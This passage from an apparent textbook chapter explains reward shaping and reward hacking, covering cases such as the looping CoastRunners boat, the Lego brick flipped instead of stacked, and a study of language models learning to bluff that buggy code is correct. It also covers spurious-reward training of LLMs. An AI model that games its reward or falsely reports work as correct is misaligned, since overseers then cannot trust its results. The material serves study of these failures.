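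Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, met this problem when they wanted the bicycle to reach a goal as well as stay upright. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that they rewarded the program for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. About half of each circle brought it nearer to the goal and earned reward, and the other half brought no penalty.

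Parr describes a soccer robot that gets a reward for scoring goals and a bonus for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" beside the ball, touching it repeatedly, and never tries to score. A designer could try to make the bonus small enough that a goal is always worth more, but Parr notes that such rewards are hard to balance. The right size depends on how many times the robot can touch the ball in the time it takes to score, which the designer may not know in advance.

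The best-known case involves a bonus that was already part of a game's scoring. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that its researchers trained a program on the score because they assumed it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle repeatedly, hitting three targets each time just after they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course normally. A target marks progress only the first time a boat hits it, but the game awards the same points for every later hit.

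### Paying for progress and charging for its loss

In all these cases the learner can return to an earlier position and keep the bonus it collected on the way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of bonus that prevents this. The designer assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which can be any measure of how promising the state looks. The bonus for moving from $s$ to $s'$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one:

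$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Their theorem states that adding this bonus to any reward leaves the set of best policies exactly as it was. To see why, add up the bonuses over an episode that visits states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, discounting each one as usual:

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

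The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first move cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on along the path, until only the first and last terms remain. If the designer gives every end state a potential of zero, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, is zero when the episode ends. In an episode that never ends, discounting shrinks this term toward zero, provided the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the learner started and not on its actions. Every policy's expected return therefore changes by the same amount, and the order of the policies stays the same. Klassen points out that this holds for all policies, not just the best ones, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original.

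The condition on end states is easy to overlook. If one ending has a potential of 10 and another has zero, the bonus gives the agent extra reward for reaching the first. Parr mentions that people sometimes also leave the discount factor out of the bonus. The sum then cancels exactly only if the task itself has no discount.

On the grid, without discounting, the potential can be minus the number of moves needed to reach the goal. A move toward the goal then earns a bonus of 1, and a move away loses 1. The potential is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal, so every path between them earns a total bonus of exactly 4. The table adds each kind of bonus to the original reward of −1 per move.

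| Route | Moves | No bonus | Potential-based bonus | +3 for each move nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 4 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| One step out and back, then the shortest path | 6 | −6 | −2 | 9 |
| Ten steps out and back, then the shortest path | 24 | −24 | −20 | 18 |

Each value in the potential-based column is 4 more than the value in the original column. A robot that never arrives gets no lasting benefit from the bonuses either, because they never add up to more than 4 and it loses a point with every move. The +3 bonus reverses the order of the routes.

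All six shortest paths return 0 under the potential-based bonus, including the four that break the vase. The theorem guarantees that the solutions that were best under the original reward stay best, whether or not the designer would accept them. A shaped reward is therefore no safer than the original, which the designer still has to check separately.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Other bonuses can also leave the best solutions unchanged. If the robot gets +1 for each move nearer the goal, nothing for a move away, and a penalty of 1 for every move, then a step away and back earns 1 and loses 2. Looping therefore lowers the total reward, and the shortest paths stay best. With a penalty of only 0.1 per move, the same two steps would gain 0.8, and the robot would earn more by looping than by reaching the goal.

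Ng and colleagues prove that any addition without the potential-based form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Parr gives the intuition for the case without discounting, where a safe bonus has to add up to zero around every closed loop. If the bonus around some loop added up to more than zero, there would be an environment whose ordinary rewards were too small to offset it, and a learner there would do best to go around the loop forever.

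Conversely, if a bonus sums to zero around every loop, it must come from a potential. To construct the potential, we can pick a starting state and assign every other state the total bonus collected on the way there. This total can't depend on the route, assuming there is a way back to the start. If two routes to the same state had different totals, following each with the same path back would make two loops with different sums, so at least one sum would not be zero. These totals are the potential, and the bonus for each move is the next state's total minus the current state's.

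A designer who knows the environment well can use other bonuses and check them by hand. The potential-based form is for the much more common case where nobody has listed all the loops, just as nobody at OpenAI seems to have anticipated the one in the lagoon.

### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one. A misleading potential can slow learning and make the learner explore the wrong places, though Parr notes that the damage is limited because the best policy doesn't change. The damage is limited in this way if the learner trains long enough to find the best policy. If it stops earlier, it may end up with a worse policy than it would have learned without the bonus.

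The ideal potential is the value of each state under an optimal policy. Klassen shows that the best achievable return from every state then becomes zero. The grid potential above has this property. With the bonus included, each step towards the goal earns 0 and each step away loses 2, so the robot can tell a good move from a bad one without looking further ahead. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train anything, but a rough estimate can still help.

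Klassen's slides go through two estimates that Ng and colleagues tested. One was for a larger grid, where each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. A move towards the goal makes roughly 0.8 steps of progress, so they took minus the distance divided by 0.8 as the potential, and also tried half that amount. The other was for a grid where the robot had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and $n$ the number of flags collected so far, the potential was

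$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

With $t = 40$, it starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. This rewards subgoals, which caused the soccer robot's problem, but it is safe here because the state records which flags the robot has, so the robot can't collect the same one twice. The same method would work for the soccer robot if the penalty for losing the ball equaled the reward for getting it.

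There is also a way to get the benefit without touching the reward. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value*, an estimate of the return from taking a given action in a given state. As Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a learner that receives potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its Q-values. To check this, let the first learner's estimates be $Q$ and the second's be $Q + \Phi$. After a move from $s$ to $s'$, the first learner's error is

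$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

and the second's is

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big[Q(s', a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s, a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

These are the same expression with the terms in a different order. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the gap between them stays at $\Phi$. This gap is the same for every action in a state, so both learners will choose actions in the same way under any rule that compares the actions' Q-values.

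Wiewiora's result means that adding a potential-based bonus to the reward has the same effect as putting knowledge about how to play into the initial value estimates, as Sutton and Barto advise. The bonus acts as a first guess, which experience gradually corrects. The +3 bonus is not equivalent to any first guess, and more experience would only make the robot better at collecting it.

Shaping can still influence which of several tied solutions a learner finds, because a first guess affects what it tries early on. If the designer raises the potential of the centre cell from −2 to −1, stepping into that cell earns a bonus of 2, while stepping into a corner earns 1. The next move cancels the difference, so all six paths still tie, but a robot that has only begun to learn is now more likely to settle on a path through the vase.

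### When people's feedback rewards the means

OpenAI suggested, plausibly, that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. But a reward learned from people's judgements can contain unintended progress bonuses, because people judge a situation partly by what they expect to follow. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them but an assistant concludes that she likes them, it will keep serving vegetables when it should be looking for healthier ice cream.

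A common method of learning a reward shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and asks which they prefer. It then fits a reward $\hat{r}$ on the assumption that people compare the total reward within each clip:

$$P(\text{first clip preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{first}} \hat{r} - \sum_{\text{second}} \hat{r}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses a grid with treasure in one corner to show what this leaves out. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both clips contain zero reward, so the formula predicts that people will be indifferent between them. But people would choose the clip in which the robot moves towards the treasure, and to fit their choices, the method has to put some reward on the cells near the treasure.

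Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. Suppose each comparison shows two one-move clips from the same state, one ending in $s$ and the other in $s'$. The reward of the shared first state cancels, so only $V(s) - V(s')$ affects the choice. With enough comparisons to connect all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, the fitted reward is a mixture of reward and value.

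Their three-state example shows that even a small amount of value in the mixture can ruin the result. The learner can *move* or *stay*, the task never ends, and the aim is a high average reward per step. We can set the final reward to 100, since its exact size doesn't matter much, and assume that a move out of the common state succeeds once in 100 tries.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | What happens on "move" |
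|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability 1/100, otherwise remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 5 | Goes to the terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 100 | Returns to the common state |

The terminal goal is what the person wants, and the instrumental goal is an unpleasant but necessary stage on the way to it. The learner can stay at the instrumental goal for any number of steps but must leave the terminal goal after one. The proxy reward is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a twentieth of the final reward instead of −1.

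A learner that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state and one in each of the others. Every 102 steps, it earns a true reward of 99 (0.97 per step) and a proxy reward of 105 (1.03 per step). A learner that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there earns a proxy reward of 5 per step, so training on the proxy favours it. Its true reward averages −1 per step, the worst possible in this environment.

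With this proxy, staying is the better policy whenever the average wait in the common state is longer than 19 steps. This holds however large the final reward is, because the bonus grows with it. The error can also be smaller than a twentieth. The values of the three states, measured from the common state, are 0, about 97 and about 99, so the second state, which is a means to the third, is almost as valuable. Replacing just over 2 per cent of the true reward with value is enough to make staying the better policy. Marklund and colleagues prove for this example that any fixed share of value, however small, leads to the worst outcome once the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough.

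The theorem of Ng and colleagues suggests that the proxy failed because it rewards the agent for being at the instrumental goal. Potential-based shaping would give a bonus once on arrival and take it back on departure, so staying would earn −1 per step as before. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* makes the same distinction for ordinary shaping, between rewarding a good state directly and rewarding an improvement on the previous state.

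The closest real case comes from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which Ibarz and colleagues trained a program to play in 2018 using a reward learned from people. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues attribute this to a reward for being in a state from which a person would expect success. Finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped all further reward, while the program kept receiving reward as long as it stayed on the top rung.

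One video game is weak evidence of how often this happens. Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real settings. They expect trouble when the learner can't return often to the states people really want, but can return often to states that are useful but have well below average reward in themselves. They illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients begin by resisting a compulsion for a minute or so and build up to longer periods. A reward learned from therapists' choices may favour these short exercises, and a cured patient stops coming, so an AI therapist that maximises that reward might repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

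Some kinds of feedback would avoid the problem. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues (2024) on learned rewards that measure how good an action is compared with the best one available. This quantity is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus whose potential is the optimal value, so it leaves the best policies unchanged. But Knox and colleagues found that programs did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated this quantity. The guarantee holds only if the bonuses cancel around every loop, and small errors in a learned reward can let a program gain reward by repeating a loop.

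Marklund and Van Roy instead change the formula that explains people's choices. It scores each clip by adding the rewards within it to the value of its last state. They fit the reward and the value as separate functions, then train the learner on the reward alone. Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and in their example even a little value left in the reward is enough to mislead the learner. The same problem arises with process rewards for language models, which score the steps of an answer as well as its result. A useful step should earn credit for bringing the answer closer, but a model should gain nothing by adding more steps of the same kind.

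## Which solution is learned when several earn the same reward

A well-chosen potential can make the grid robot learn faster, but all six shortest paths still tie. The trained robot has to take one of them, so something other than the reward determines whether the vase survives. This may be chance, the learning algorithm, the network's structure, or what the system learned before this training.

### What counts as an even choice

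If a robot chooses at random among its best options, how often it breaks the vase depends on whether those options are whole paths or single moves. If it picks one of the six shortest paths with equal probability, it breaks the vase 2/3 of the time, because four of them cross the centre. If it instead chooses evenly at each cell among the moves that lie on some shortest path, it breaks the vase 1/2 of the time. Its first move takes it right or down, and from either cell, one such move leads into the centre and the other continues along the edge. Each edge path now has probability 1/4 and each path through the centre 1/8, because the robot has to choose between two moves again in the centre but has only one available in the corner.

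Both robots get a return of −4 on every run, and neither way of choosing is more neutral than the other, so a designer can't calculate the probability of an unwanted solution by counting the solutions that earn the same reward.

### How an early lead grows

Most learners don't keep choosing evenly among strategies that earn the same reward. In the earlier example, strategies A, B and C earn 1, 1 and 0 and start with equal probabilities. If the learner happens to try A first, the reward changes their scores by 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A is now almost three times as likely as B, even though both earn the same reward.

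The average update then widens the gap. Round the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an expected reward $J$ of 0.8. The average push on each score is $\pi(a)(r(a) - J)$, as before:

| Strategy | Probability | Reward | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 × (−0.8) = −0.16 |

A and B both beat the average by 0.2, but the learner tries A three times as often, so A's score, $H(A)$, rises three times as fast as B's score, $H(B)$. The ratio of A's probability to B's is $e^{H(A) - H(B)}$, which grows whenever A's score rises faster than B's.

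We can follow this ratio exactly if the learner takes many small average steps. The quantities $e^{-H(A)}$ and $e^{-H(B)}$ then fall at the same rate, so the difference between them never changes. Together with the fact that the three pushes sum to zero, this fixes how A and B divide the probability at each stage:

| Probability left on C | A | B | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 3 |
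| 10% | 72% | 18% | 3.9 |
| 1% | 90% | 9% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3% | 31 |

B becomes rarer even though it never earns less than A. This happens because C earns less than both. Without C, the updates would average to zero. But a sizable task almost always has some worse option that training moves the policy away from.

Learners that use value estimates can also settle on a solution they happened to find early. When the grid robot earned a discounted +1 for arriving, repeated runs passed a positive estimate back to the start along one path. A robot that always takes the move with the highest estimate will follow that path every time and never try another that is just as good.

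### A penalty for leaving the starting model, and a bonus for randomness

Designers can also break ties deliberately. When they train a language model, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

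The KL penalty also serves as a limit on reward hacking, but here its effect on ties matters. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one strategy to another can't help, so $r(a) - \beta \log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ must be the same for every strategy. Rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

A and B earn the same reward, so the exponential multiplies both by the same factor, and their ratio stays 3 to 1 for any $\beta$.

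A bonus for *entropy*, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi(a)$, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability, breaks the tie differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows how the two are related:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_a \pi(a) \log \pi_0(a)$$

The KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus an extra reward for whatever the starting model already did often. Without the extra reward, the optimum is proportional to $e^{r(a)/\beta}$, and A and B get equal shares. With $\beta = 0.5$ the results are:

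| Training objective | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 73% | 24% | 3% |
| Reward with entropy bonus | 47% | 47% | 6% |

An even split isn't necessarily safer. If the grid robot's bonus counts the randomness of its later moves as well as its next one, the entropies of the moves add up to the entropy of the whole path. Among the shortest paths, the bonus is then highest when all six are equally likely, so the robot breaks the vase 2/3 of the time. It would break the vase only half the time if it chose evenly between moves at each cell. The KL penalty isn't safer in general either. It protects the vase if the starting robot mostly kept to the edge, but if that robot mostly drove through the centre, the penalty preserves that habit.

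### Fewer ways of being right

Ties are common when engineers train language models with a *verifier*, a program or model that checks an output and assigns the reward. In mathematics, the verifier typically gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so all correct solutions to a problem earn the same reward. According to *Random Policy Valuation Is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, presented in 2026, this kind of training often leads to *diversity collapse*, in which the model ends up producing only a few of the solutions it could have given.

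Researchers disagree about whether the objective itself causes the collapse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) states as a proposition that, without any penalty or bonus, the best policy puts all its probability on a single correct response. But its proof shows only that this policy is as good as any other distribution over correct responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as merely opposing it. In the example with A and B, both strategies score equally under the objective, which suggests that the collapse comes from optimising it in steps whose size depends on how common each strategy already is.

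*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse* proposes dividing the reward for each outcome by the outcome's current probability, which fits this diagnosis well. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A's reward becomes 1/0.6, or about 1.67, B's becomes 5, and C's remains 0, so the average is now 2. If an update treats these as ordinary rewards, the average pushes are −0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.4 for C. Training therefore moves probability towards B, the rarer good strategy, and stops when A and B each have half.

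*Random Policy Valuation* instead evaluates a policy that chooses every step uniformly at random. In a task that branches like a tree and gives a reward of only 1 or 0 at the end, the value of a step under this policy is the chance that random continuations lead to a correct answer. A positive value means that at least one correct answer lies ahead, so a learner that keeps taking the step with the highest value must reach one. When several steps can lead to a correct answer, this learner takes the one whose random continuations are most likely to be correct. If 3 of 4 continuations from one step are correct and 1 of 4 from another, it always takes the first.

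A KL penalty with the right optimum may not be enough either, because the learner may be unable to represent that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this with eight small, randomly generated starting models whose outputs were valid between 25 and 42 per cent of the time. The policies being trained could base each symbol only on the one before it. In all eight cases, training with a KL penalty and a heavily weighted reward brought validity close to 100 per cent, while entropy fell towards zero. The policies also moved away from the target, which keeps the starting model's proportions among valid outputs. Policies with the same limitation could come much closer to the target, but the closest by one measure was valid only 43 per cent of the time on average. A policy this simple that covers every valid output also produces many invalid ones, so training reduces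 coverage to raise validity. Large language models are far more flexible, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strongly it affects them.

### Simple rules and shared habits

So far, each strategy has had its own score. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so what it learns in one affects what it does in others. This tends to favour solutions that a simple rule can describe. For example, the grid robot could follow the rule "go right until the wall, then go down", which happens to avoid the vase. If the vase stood in the top-right corner, a robot following this rule would break it every time, though the reward and the return would be unchanged.

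Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed this in supervised learning in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of vehicles, so that either half was enough to determine the label. The trained networks relied on the digits, which are easier to tell apart, and practically ignored the vehicles. A similar preference may explain some cases where a trained program pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings, such as running to the right instead of collecting a coin.

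Lessons can also carry over between tasks and break a tie that looks exact on any one of them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study a model that has to say whether a program is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns $r$ if a test confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns $b$ without any check, even when the program is buggy and the answer is a bluff. When the model's counterexamples work with probability $p$, the two answers tie on a buggy program if $pr = b$. The expected push from a group of $n$ sampled answers is

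$$(n-1)\,h\,(1-h)\,(\mu_B - \mu_C)$$

where $h$ is the probability of answering "buggy" and $\mu_B$ and $\mu_C$ are the expected rewards for the two answers. At the tie, this is zero. But the training set also contains correct programs, on which "correct" really is the right answer, and learning to give it there makes the model more likely to give it on buggy programs too. The tie therefore breaks in favour of bluffing, at least until the model has settled how to answer on the correct programs and they stop pushing.

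Bottman and Oblomkov also show that two rewards can have the same expected value at the start of training and lead to opposite results. They compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In one logic task, they set the rewards so that an honest attempt initially earned 95 per cent as much as a bluff. Over 160 steps, all four models trained with the checker bluffed more at first, but ended up giving the honest answer on 68 to 85 per cent of the relevant problems. All four trained with the lottery ended up bluffing almost every time. Honest attempts earned more from the checker as the model improved, whereas the lottery's odds never changed. A designer who compares expected rewards only at the start of training would miss this difference.

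### Random rewards and what pretraining left behind

A language model is *pretrained* on a large amount of text before reinforcement learning, so it starts with strong habits. Their influence is clearest when the reward carries no information, so that every answer has the same expected reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this case with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised for mathematics. They trained it for 300 steps on several rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before this training, it solved 49.4 per cent of them.

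| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: every response had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training on random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from training on correct ones. Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to *code reasoning*, in which the model writes Python code and predicts its output, since it can't run the code. Before training, 65 per cent of the model's responses contained code, and 60.9 per cent of those were right, compared with roughly a third of the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to over 90 per cent. Averaged over the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code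 accounted for 58.3 per cent of the gain.

To test whether code was a cause of the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model open each response with a sentence saying that it would use Python. Its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same opening cut the accuracy of Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Training that reinforces existing habits helps only when those habits are good, and spurious rewards didn't reliably help other model families. The Llama models and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed flat or got worse.

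### Why did the random rewards help?

The result is puzzling because a random reward shouldn't push the model in any direction on average. Shao and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If most answers are correct, random rewards reinforce many correct ones but also penalise many. In the revised version of their paper, they attribute the drift to *clipping*, a safeguard that stops an update from reinforcing a word or word fragment once its probability is, say, 20 per cent above its earlier level. This holds back unlikely choices more than likely ones. A choice with probability 0.05 reaches the limit at 0.06, but one with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible.

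Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated this kind of drift in a problem with two equally good options. GRPO moved towards whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, which follows the plain policy gradient, did not. On mathematics problems with random rewards, two algorithms without GRPO's shortcuts left performance unchanged. GRPO raised it in one run and lowered it in another that used a different random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices.

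Clipping is probably not the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that it affected at most 0.2 per cent of the updates to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that accuracy often rose without it. A stronger version of Llama also improved, from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps of unclipped training, before the run became unstable and performance fell sharply. They propose that stronger models suffer less from random rewards. In a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are correct, the expected loss of credit to the correct answers is $n_c(G - n_c)/G$. For 16 answers, this is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But this loss equals the credit that accurate rewards would have given, so the formula shows only that random rewards don't, on average, push the model in any direction. This helps explain why strong models have steadier training curves,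 but not why they improve.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, it reproduced none. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. They also note that the usual chat format lowers the untrained model's score, so part of the apparent gain comes from adapting to the format.

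Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, found that layers 18 to 20 determine whether the network retrieves a memorised answer, and they could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling particular neurons there. On a benchmark that they regard as free from leaked problems, the gains were small, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that these gains came from the model learning to set out its solutions properly.

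Memory can't account for everything, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains on synthetic problems. They took two versions of OLMo2, one from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more task-focused data. Each learner trained on exactly the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination:

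| Source of responses | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Since the responses and rewards were identical, the difference between the learners must come from the models. In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the score of a later version of OLMo2 on real problems rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent.

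The best results are much higher than the averages, so luck still plays a large part. Leaked problems probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and clipping may contribute to the direction of the drift. Pretraining seems to determine which behaviours are close enough to emerge, and chance then affects whether they do. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running a spurious reward as a control. If a carefully designed reward gives no more improvement than a random one, the designer has no evidence that its content made a difference.

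### Looking for the solutions that training passed over

A designer who sees only one trained system can't tell which of its behaviors the reward required. The easiest remedy is to repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the results. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed why this comparison is important, mainly in supervised learning. Networks that differed only in their seeds scored almost the same on ordinary tests, but their scores varied much more under changed conditions, for example when networks that detect eye disease were given images from a type of camera absent from their training data.

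Systems that earn the same reward in training may look identical until conditions change. If the designer blocks the top-right corner of the grid, a robot that goes round the top edge gets stuck, while one that goes through the centre doesn't. This shows that the robots take different routes, but someone still has to look at the vase to learn which route is unacceptable.

Comparing seeds can miss rare solutions. If a solution turns up in one run out of ten on average, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten seeds will not produce it, and it takes 29 seeds to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. More seeds don't help with a bias that all the runs share. For example, every run that fine-tunes Qwen2.5-Math-7B starts from the same pretrained model, with the same tendency to use Python. Changing the starting model or the algorithm gives a better test, though it takes more resources.

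Instead of waiting for chance to produce an alternative, a designer can reward the learner for finding one. In *One Solution Is Not All You Need* (2020), Kumar, Kumar and colleagues gave a single network an extra input $z$, which they drew at random for each episode. A second network tried to guess $z$ from the states the learner visited. The learner earned a bonus when its behaviour made $z$ easy to guess, but only in episodes whose return came close to the best known:

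$$\text{reward} = r(s,a) + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\big[\,G \ge G_{\text{best}} - \epsilon\,\big]\,\log q(z \mid s)$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability the second network assigns to the true $z$, $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus, and $\epsilon$ is the loss of return the designer will tolerate. After training, each value of $z$ produces a different way of doing the task well. Kumar and colleagues later put obstacles in front of simulated walking robots or disabled some of their motors. They could then try each learned behaviour and keep the one that still worked.

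The behaviours this method finds depend on how it measures difference and how many behaviours it learns. If the state leaves out the vase, the second network can distinguish a broken vase from a whole one only by the robot's route. With only two values of $z$, the learner might settle on the two edge paths, which share only the start and goal cells. Both would earn the full reward, and the second network would distinguish them easily, but neither would touch the vase. The designer might then conclude that the reward was safe, although four of the six best paths go through the centre.

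## Checking whether a higher score can mean a worse result

In a DeepMind experiment, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. In one version, it flipped the red brick upside down instead. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the arm earned reward for the height of the red brick's underside when the arm was not touching the brick. Flipping the brick raises its underside and is much easier than stacking.

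The designers presumably chose this measure because the underside is high in a finished stack. But a brick lying upside down on the table has its underside just as high. With real Lego it would be slightly higher, because the flipped brick stands on its studs, while in a stack the lower brick's studs fit inside the upper one, so a flipped brick could outscore a stack. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller specification would require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick.

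*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), the original report, attributes the flip to a grasping reward that the team had calculated from the wrong point on the brick. The team added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick because, when every episode began with both bricks on the table, the arm never learned the full task from a reward for finished stacks alone. (That reward was enough when episodes instead started at points along the runs of an already trained controller.) In the published version, the arm earned the grasping reward when the brick was at least 3 cm above the table, which the team reasoned was possible only if the arm was holding it. As with the targets in CoastRunners, a higher reward indicated progress only if the learner earned it the way the designers intended.

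### When two rewards are hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give an exact definition of this kind of disagreement. They compare a proxy reward with the *true reward*, which fully captures the intended task. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > V_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad V_{\text{true}}(\pi') < V_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

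We can call a pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ a *reversal* if changing from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If there are no reversals, the rewards are *unhackable*. Whether there are any depends on the environment and on which policies we consider.

The grid robot's switch from a six-move route around the vase to a four-move route through it is a reversal. The proxy return, at −1 per move, rises from −6 to −4, while a true return that also subtracts 10 for breaking the vase falls from −6 to −14.

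If we consider only the six shortest paths, there is no reversal, because the proxy gives all of them −4 and a tie doesn't count. The rewards are therefore unhackable on this set, although four of the six paths break the vase. Unhackability guarantees that raising the proxy return never lowers the true return, but the learner can still settle on the worse of two policies that tie under the proxy.

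Skalse and colleagues ask whether any reversal exists, without trying to predict which policies training will pass through. Their reasons are that researchers understand the training of large networks poorly, and that training often stops well short of the best policy. A later improvement in the algorithm can then change the behaviour suddenly.

### Cleaning three rooms

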